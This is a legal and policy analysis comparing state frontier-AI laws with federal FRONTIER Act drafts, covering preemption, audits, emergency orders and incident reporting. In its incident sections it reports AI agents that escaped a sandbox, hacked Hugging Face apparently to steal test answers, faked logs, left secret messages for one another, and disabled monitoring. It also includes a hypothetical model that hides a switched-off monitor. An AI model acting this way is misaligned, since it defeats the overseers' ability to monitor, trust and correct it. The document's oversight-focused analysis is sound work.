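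The requirements for transparency reports changed less. The July bill takes its requirement for a machine-readable format from Illinois. It also refers to "the summaries described in this subsection", but the subsection describes none. If a developer first releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the bill lets the developer postpone the public report, provided the Under Secretary gets the report immediately.

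Both federal texts narrow the states' ban on false statements to those that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report. The narrower ban would not cover a false claim in the safety framework.

### Where the reports go

Under the June draft, CAISI would have received the reports. The draft would also have established CAISI by statute, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the power to charge fees. The CAISI section would have expired after three years.

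The July bill gives nearly all of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill does not mention CAISI. The essay describes CAISI as short of money and talent, and expresses doubt that another Commerce office would do better. The bill authorizes no money for the new office, and its only fees cover the cost of registration. This is a serious omission because the office would have to write several sets of rules in its first six months.

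The same office would receive incident reports. Both federal texts make the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if someone is. The July bill also makes it reportable when a model deceives its developer, as state law does.

State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could opt in to receive the federal reports and then sue developers for breaking the federal rules. They would normally have to notify the US attorney general first, and they could not pursue a violation while a federal lawsuit about it was under way. The states' emergency offices would have no comparable right to the reports.

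### Whistleblowers

The June draft's whistleblower section barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it omitted California's and Illinois's requirements that developers tell employees about their rights and run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The July bill has no whistleblower section, which ARI listed among the bill's main faults. The omission makes it harder for the government to learn between audits that a developer has broken its framework.

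California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the July preemption clause covers developers' disclosures, not their treatment of employees. A safety researcher in San Francisco could report a federal violation to the Commerce Department and rely on state law if the company fired her for reporting it, at least when the report revealed a specific and substantial danger. The RAISE Act would not give a colleague in New York equivalent protection.

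### A breach that lasts 30 days

Suppose a large frontier developer takes its safety framework off its website and restores it 30 days later. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and has no rule making each day a separate violation. If a court treats the lapse as one violation, the maximum penalty for all 30 days is $1 million.

Under the June and July federal texts, each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine for a 30-day violation is $30 million rather than $1 million. For a company with $600 million in yearly revenue, this raises the possible fine from about 0.2 percent of revenue to 5 percent. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $30 million is only 0.15 percent, although the maximum keeps growing until the company complies.

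The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may still be less stringent, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing breach to one violation a day. That is possible, but the federal limit also applies to each violation, so a company that both withheld its framework and failed to report an incident would owe up to $2 million a day. For a long breach, the federal text gives prosecutors a much clearer basis for a large fine.

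The July bill would also allow fines on frontier developers too small for the states to fine. These developers could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a transparency report.

### Auditors and verifiers

The June draft would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization every six months to check compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. The July bill separates these two jobs. It requires all large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, which closely follows the Illinois section, including the developer's right to restrict the auditor's note-taking. Only very large developers must have a licensed organization assess whether their precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

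No state has a comparable adequacy test in force, so the sponsors had to write one. The test is whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," meaning that the verifier finds a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This may be a weak standard. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. A verifier who expected the model to bring $50 billion in yearly benefits could approve it without asking for any further safeguard, even if a cheap one existed.

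After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. But the section's penalties don't cover a failure to make the recommended corrections. The bill calls for regulations from the Under Secretary on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might require some corrections, but it doesn't make clear whom they would bind.

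A developer whose safeguards stop only 90 percent of attempts to extract weapons instructions could therefore receive a report calling the safeguards inadequate, respond honestly and still release the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, calls the legislation "still a visibility bill at heart."

The bill does more than Illinois does to keep verifiers strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. Nat Purser, US policy director at the AI auditing institute AVERI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits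 over a catastrophe except those alleging willful misconduct.

The starting date is also uncertain. Adequacy assessments become compulsory one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organization with capacity to take on the work, so they would never become compulsory if no organization qualified. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of August. If the first license followed in December 2027, the assessments would become compulsory in December 2028, almost a year after Illinois's audits begin.

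### Emergency orders

The July bill's other large addition lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Neither the state laws nor the June draft includes this power. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the secretary could issue the order first. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based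 on current facts.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its most valuable product for several weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

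These orders would cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise. A developer therefore could not avoid an order by distilling the model into a smaller one that the computing threshold would not cover.

The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction like the one Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 would be unenforceable if officials based it on such a risk, though they could try to justify it on other grounds.

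The bill's weak point is its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." It takes the meaning of catastrophic risk from the state laws, which define it as any foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Read literally, the bill covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A developer that acknowledges in its own framework that its model poses such a risk might already be subject to a shutdown. The states wrote their definition to establish what companies must disclose, and it needs an added test of urgency before it can be used to determine when the government may stop a product.

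### The three preemption clauses

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June clause would have barred states for three years from "establishing, continuing in effect, or enforcing" any law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model." The words "continuing in effect" cover existing laws. The forum expected the clause to most affect the California, New York and Illinois laws. State rules on how companies offer or use AI after release would have stayed in force.

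Under the FRONTIER Act, states may not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three fields: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The clause is narrower than the June version because it doesn't cover everything about model development. It is also permanent, because the sponsors dropped the three-year limit without replacing it.

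The narrower wording would matter most for laws that states have not yet passed. The June clause would have stopped states from banning unreasonably risky releases. The July clause probably would not, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. It would still stop states from requiring a license or other approval before release if the requirement related to catastrophic risk, because the sponsors included such requirements in the auditing field.

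By November, both groups of sponsors had moved toward a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act doesn't preempt stronger state laws either.

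"Stronger" will need a definition, because SB 53 has a slower incident deadline than the July bill but also has a whistleblower section, which the July bill lacks. If courts compared whole statutes, California's law might count as weaker and lose both provisions. If they compared one provision at a time, it would keep its whistleblower section. A clause allowing states to enforce any additional requirement would avoid the problem.

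### Whether "new" spares the existing laws

The July clause doesn't define "new." The word could refer to obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, in which case SB 53 would survive, since its duties began in January 2026. This reading would explain why the word is there, because a clause meant to displace every state rule in the three fields would not need it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, seems to read the clause this way, writing that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws" going forward.

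Trahan's office evidently intended the clause to cover existing laws. Its summary of the July bill names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statutes the clause targets. The clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which fits that intention. On this reading, "new" might mean additional to whatever federal law requires. But a court would start with the text of the bill, which does not include the sponsor's summary. On the text alone, the reading that spares existing laws looks somewhat stronger, though a company facing an Illinois audit would have good reason to litigate.

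| Federal clause | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Main duties suspended for three years | Same | Same, including the audits |
| July bill, if "new" spares existing laws | Survives, but California could not add duties in the three fields | Survives, but the new office could not add reporting rules | Disclosure duties survive; the 2028 audits are uncertain |
| July bill, if it does not | Whistleblower section probably survives | Almost nothing survives | Whistleblower section probably survives |
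| Federal floor | Survives, and California can add to it | Survives, and the office can add rules | Survives, including the audits |

Even the reading that favors the states might not protect Illinois's audit requirement, because the audits start only in 2028. If Congress passed the July bill in March 2027, a developer could argue that the requirement was new because no audit was due until the next year. Illinois would reply that the requirement was already law. Congress could settle the dispute by adding a cutoff date tied to either enactment or first compliance.

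New York's RAISE Act would be affected differently, because any reporting or disclosure rule that its new office issued after the federal law passed would look new on almost any reading. The act would then survive only as it stood when the federal law passed.

If the clause does displace existing laws, it could also leave a gap, because it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Federal safety frameworks would not be due for another year, and the incident reporting system could take 180 days to set up. If the bill were signed in March 2027, a California developer could lawfully take its framework off its website that month and publish nothing in its place until March 2028. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and they could prevent it by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal ones begin.

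### California's own clause on federal standards

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require companies to send reports to California.

A developer that wants to use this option tells the office, and from then on it satisfies SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53, and California can seek its own penalty. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

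The June draft had California's 15-day deadline but left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, so the office might have refused to designate it. The July bill has a 72-hour deadline and includes deception, which makes it a much better candidate for designation. If the office designated it, California's attorney general could still see companies' reports by opting in to the federal system.

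This option is useful only while SB 53 remains enforceable, because if Congress displaced its reporting duty, there would be no state duty left to satisfy. SB 53 would remain enforceable under a federal floor, or under the July clause if "new" is read to exclude existing laws.

### What Congress can copy and what it has to write

The computing threshold, the framework topics, the contents of transparency reports, the quarterly summaries and Illinois's compliance audit can move into federal law almost unchanged. The definition of catastrophic risk can too, as long as Congress uses it only for disclosure. The sponsors changed the state wording in several places in June, including the single-incident rule and the deception category, and returned to it in July. That suggests the states' drafting was better than the sponsors' first replacement.

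The new sections on verifiers and emergency orders fill about 34 of the July bill's 74 pages, roughly twice as many as the section with the disclosure, reporting and audit duties. Congress also needs new text for the agency's budget, whistleblower protection, effective dates and the relationship with state law. The state statutes are little help with most of these, though California's whistleblower section would be a good starting point.

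The sponsors turned the June draft into a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress, and the text shows some signs of haste, such as references to lettered subsections of a definitions section that is numbered. Those errors are easy to correct. The preemption clause is harder to fix because the sponsors disagree about what it should do as well as how to word it. After an incident, Congress could probably adopt the disclosure rules within days, but it would do better to have text ready beforehand if it wanted a power to stop dangerous models or any limit on state law.

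## Whether the reporting rules would capture a serious incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that prompt incident reports would keep officials informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety," but its definition of a reportable incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, none of the three state laws would require the developer to report it until the theft led to a death or injury. If Congress copied that definition after an AI incident, federal officials might learn of the next one too late to prevent the damage.

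### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
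- **Deception:** a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list. The Illinois law does too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also requires death or bodily injury before the theft of model weights counts.

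Under the theft and loss-of-control clauses, an incident is reportable if it injures even one person, but not if it causes only property damage, however large. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, the loss-of-control clause would not apply, and the damage would be below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

California's legislature added some of these harm conditions when it cut back the bill in September 2025. It used slightly wider wording in the whistleblower chapter, where *Labor Code section 1107* also counts weight theft that causes property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, not what a company must report.

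The catastrophe clause is the hardest to interpret. On the most natural reading, a developer owes a report only once a disaster meets the definition's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. On a broader reading, smaller harm would also count if it came from a risk that could have become catastrophic. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that killed three people before doctors contained it, the developer would have to report it on the broader reading but probably not on the natural one. A developer could also argue that an unprecedented disaster was not "foreseeable" and so did not come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A court might well reject that argument, but its ruling would come long after the reporting deadline.

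### The deadlines

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The New York text doesn't specify which starting point governs if the two differ.

Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster and Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, starts the 72 hours only once there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which removes the ambiguity in New York's law.

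When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how many days it lasts. A company might have good reason to believe on March 1, 2027, that its model had caused an injury, but not confirm it until March 20. In Illinois, the report would be due by March 4. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 20 and had until April 4 to report it.

All three states require faster notice in emergencies. When a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding out. In New York, the developer must also file the 72-hour report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

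The emergency rule has a serious gap, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use them to attack a hospital the next day, the theft would not yet qualify. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but these laws would not require it to.

### Who receives the reports and what stays confidential

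California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York developers will report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois developers will report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The public can also submit reports, but the agencies don't have to review them.

A developer's incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Neither state requires the report to include the model's name, the cause, or any steps taken to prevent a repeat. New York's office could add these items by rule.

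All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident." Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, including federal agencies. In California they must first "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion.

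The states will issue yearly reports with anonymized and aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may contain little detail, because so few companies train frontier models that even a short description of an incident could identify the developer.

Secrecy also has a drawback for safety. If one developer reports a new method of stealing weights, the statutes let officials tell other agencies but create no process for warning other developers whose weights could be stolen the same way. The developer that reported the theft is free to warn them itself.

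### Four cases under the state laws

The first three cases below are hypothetical and assume that all three laws are in force. The fourth happened in July 2026, when only California's law was in force.

In the first case, hackers copy a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers, and nobody has yet been injured. No report is due, because the theft clause requires death or bodily injury and no catastrophe has occurred. The deception clause could apply only if the model itself had tricked the developer as part of the theft. If the thieves used the model to injure someone six months later, a report would be due when the developer learned of the connection. The text doesn't indicate how direct the connection must be. By then officials would have lost six months in which they could have looked for the thieves or warned likely targets.

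In the second case, criminals use a model to attack a payments company, causing $1.4 billion in damage but no injuries. Only the catastrophe clause could apply, and whether a report is due depends on how closely the criminals supervised the model. If the model carried out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," a report is due. If the criminals approved each step, a report probably isn't due, even if the damage were ten times as large, because the states count expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not with cyberattacks.

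Many real attacks would probably fall between these extremes. The criminals might choose the target and then leave the model to work for two days, and the statutes don't define "meaningful." Destroyed data probably counts toward the total loss because property includes intangible property, but lost sales might not. Investigators could need weeks to establish that the total had passed $1 billion, and the developer might not know at first that the attackers had used its model, so even a required report could arrive long after the attack.

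In the third case, a developer's own engineers use a new model for routine programming. The model switches off a monitoring tool and writes log entries that make the tool appear to be running. The deception clause was written for this kind of event and requires no injury. The exception for evaluations doesn't apply because the incident took place during ordinary work. A report is due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, provided the behavior demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

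That condition gives the developer wide discretion. It could decide that the model was only taking a shortcut on a dull task and that the risk of a catastrophe had not changed. An outside expert might think that the model, by fooling its overseers even once, had shown the ability that makes a loss of control possible. The developer judges first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that there was a question.

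The fourth case is a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In July 2026 a Claude model under test attacked a real software project but caused no harm. California's law probably didn't require a report. The loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is injured, and the deception clause covers only deception of the developer, Anthropic, so it wouldn't apply even if the model deceived the people who ran the project.

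The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of some other ability could still trigger a report. Developers' quarterly confidential summaries might not cover the UK test, because they concern a developer's internal use of its models.

### How the federal texts change the results

The June discussion draft removed the requirement of actual harm but left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Without the harm requirement, officials would have learned about stolen weights much earlier than under the state laws, even though the draft kept California's deadlines. But by leaving out deception, the draft dropped the only kind of incident that the states require companies to report before anyone is harmed.

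The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act restored the deception clause and kept the injury requirement out of the other clauses. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. In the state laws, three of the four kinds do require harm. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, as Illinois does.

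| Case | State laws | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | No report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Cyberattack causing $1.4 billion in damage | Due if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Similar to the states, but without the single-incident limit | Also due if the model gave nonpublic help with a "cyber weapon" |
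| Deception during internal use | Due if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not as deception, but perhaps as loss of control | Due on the states' condition, and perhaps as loss of control |
| UK test | Probably no report | Perhaps, as loss of control | Perhaps, as loss of control |

The FRONTIER Act would make the cyberattack easier to classify, because malicious software that criminals wrote with a model's help could count even if they directed every step. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon," so the dispute could shift from how much the criminals supervised the model to whether the software qualifies as one.

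Whether Anthropic would have had to report the UK test depends on the meaning of "loss of control," which neither the bill nor the state laws define. If the phrase covers a model that attacks a target its testers did not intend, Anthropic would have had to report the test within 72 hours of learning the facts. The bill's exception for evaluations would not help, because it applies only to the deception clause. If the phrase means that nobody could stop the model, Anthropic might not have had to report the test.

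Without a harm requirement, vague terms could lead companies to report many trivial incidents. "Unauthorized access" to weights could include an engineer opening a file after her permission had expired, and "loss of control" could include a programming agent deleting the wrong folder. A company facing fines of up to $1 million a day would have good reason to report both.

The bill also appears to have a drafting mistake in its most urgent provision. Developers must report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours "except as provided in paragraph (2)," which requires them to report imminent dangers to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Read literally, the exception means that developers would report the most dangerous incidents to law enforcement but not to the federal office for AI security. Congress could fix this by requiring both reports.

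The federal office could do more with a report than any state agency can. It could require additional details by regulation, and after an incident it could order a very large developer to undergo a special outside assessment. It would keep incident reports confidential and give Congress and the president anonymized summaries each year, starting in 2028. If New York accepted a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, it would still receive reports, because its law requires companies to send the state copies at the same time.

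### What the November revisions add

The revised FRONTIER Act that Representative Trahan outlined in November would add near misses and incidents that a developer should have known about.

The "should have known" standard addresses a perverse incentive in the state laws. Under those laws, a developer must report only once it discovers an incident, or at least learns enough to suspect one, so a company that barely monitors its models has less to report than a careful one. In the case of the switched-off monitoring tool, a careless developer might never notice and would have no duty to report. Under the new standard, it could be liable if reasonable monitoring would have revealed the deception. But a court would decide in hindsight what was reasonable, when the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

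Near misses would probably include the UK test, since the attack was real but caused no harm. They might also include an attempt to steal weights that the developer's security team stopped. But a large AI company may block hostile login attempts every day, and if each one counted as a near miss, the reports would be useless. Much will depend on how the full text defines a near miss.

### Early warning and too many reports

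Aviation has collected data on near misses for far longer than the AI industry, and a recent disaster shows the value and limits of such data. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had failed to act on safety data about the airport. According to Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA’s safety management system*, the data pointed to more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial planes there in the preceding three years, which is about 14 a day.

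A rule that counted only deaths and injuries would have missed those warnings. This is strong evidence for collecting reports of near misses, and against the states' harm requirement. But the FAA had the data and the collision still happened. The finding establishes that collecting reports did not lead officials to act, but not that they overlooked the danger because they had too many reports. An aviation bill in the U.S. Congress includes a section on reporting close encounters and analyzing the data, so its drafters evidently thought both were necessary.

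The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Aviation officials can define a near miss by the distance between two aircraft, but no one has a comparable measure of how close a model came to escaping control. AI developers also run far fewer models than airlines run flights, although each model may do millions of tasks. An office could learn less from 14 vague reports a day about programming agents than from one good report a month.

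Fear of punishment could also make near-miss reports less candid. The Illinois attorney general receives incident reports directly and can sue the companies that send them. The FRONTIER Act would give the same two roles to state attorneys general who opted in. A developer that described a near miss frankly might give them evidence that it had broken its own safety framework, so its lawyers would want the report to reveal as little as possible. Congress could protect developers from penalties based on a near miss they reported promptly, while keeping the penalties for hiding one. Some careless companies would escape a fine, but officials would probably learn more about near misses.

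Congress could reduce the volume of reports by sorting incidents by severity. According to CSIS, California's law and the European code of practice already set reporting deadlines this way. A federal law could require a report within 72 hours for deaths, serious deception and the successful theft of model weights, and within 24 hours when lives are in danger, even if no one has been hurt yet. Developers could list minor near misses in the confidential quarterly summaries they already prepare.

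Over-reporting is least concerning for stolen model weights. Successful thefts should be rare, and officials would want to know about one immediately because the developer can't recover the copies. Congress could limit the clause to deliberate access by someone who had no right to the weights, which would exclude an engineer whose permission had expired.

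## What the first year of state implementation shows

In July 2026, more than six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A state official told legislators that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and California's attorney general relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI in November. These two decisions are the best public evidence so far of how SB 53 works, because the state has not published how many reports it has received.

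### The state's reporting portal

California's Office of Emergency Services runs the reporting system through its cybersecurity center. The system's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers can also use the portal to send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

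The page gives no figures for incident reports, summaries or staff. Cal OES's list of past publications, *Reports to the Legislature*, doesn't include an SB 53 report either, but the first one isn't due until January 2027.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If each sent a summary every three months, the office would have received roughly 15 to 24 summaries by the end of September. The real number could be lower, because a company may choose another reasonable schedule and has to summarize only the assessments it has made. A few employees could read that many documents, but they would need to know enough about frontier models to notice what a company had left out.

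According to the author notes in the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. On this limited evidence, California seems to be hiring from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees.

### What companies have published

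SB 53 requires large frontier developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites but not to file them with the state, and it doesn't assign any agency to check them. The record is clearest for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published its framework shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI has published its Preparedness Framework, and it released a system card with its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026.

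It is harder to establish whether every covered company has met its duties. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told an August 10 hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She did not accuse a particular company, but if the chair of the committee that reviewed the bill could not tell after seven months, most readers of these documents probably can't either.

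An independent reviewer could check whether a framework covers all ten required topics, but would find little basis in the statute for judging how well it addresses them. Outside groups have therefore used their own criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July 2026. SB 53 allows a company to weaken such a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

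A Stanford group's study provides a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. Only three of the 13 companies in the study regularly reported incidents, and average transparency scores had fallen over the preceding year, according to CalMatters. If the group repeats the study, comparing the companies SB 53 covers with the others would give better evidence of the law's effect than an overall rise or fall in scores.

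### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which would violate SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

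OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

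OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit centers on the Hugging Face hack, so the case may never resolve what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

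The complaint is good evidence that publication helps outsiders find possible violations. A small group compared two public documents and raised a specific objection within days of the release. But OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests and interpreted the results. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If a company can also resolve unclear wording in its own favor, even that minimum is hard to enforce.

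SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI explained its framework in a system card, which would not be enough if the explanation changed the conditions for the safeguards. If it only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had nothing to republish. Federal drafters could reduce such disputes by requiring each framework to state exactly what triggers a safeguard, and by letting an agency settle unclear wording before a release.

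### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The test environment's only outside connection was a service that fetched public software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

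At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's harm conditions support this conclusion, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

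The distinction became important later in August, when METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. The two research groups found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Faking logs could well count as deceiving the developer, which SB 53 makes reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The argument for a report was stronger at the end of August than when Snow testified.

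A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is correct, but it does not settle whether the faked logs should have triggered a report.

OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could examine. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behavior as early as May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. An Illinois auditor will not depend on the company's permission in this way.

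In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This resembles the earlier hypothetical case of a model that switches off a monitoring tool. If this was deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell Cal OES. The public can't check whether it did, because incident reports are confidential.

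### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack in September 2026. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena for more information about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). His office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

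Bonta sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack.

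OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public learned the larger number through the attorney general's investigation, not from SB 53's reporting system.

Xinhua describes claims under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua mentions no claim for penalties under SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a practice that violates another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

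The older law's fines are low. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled, might produce a much larger sum.

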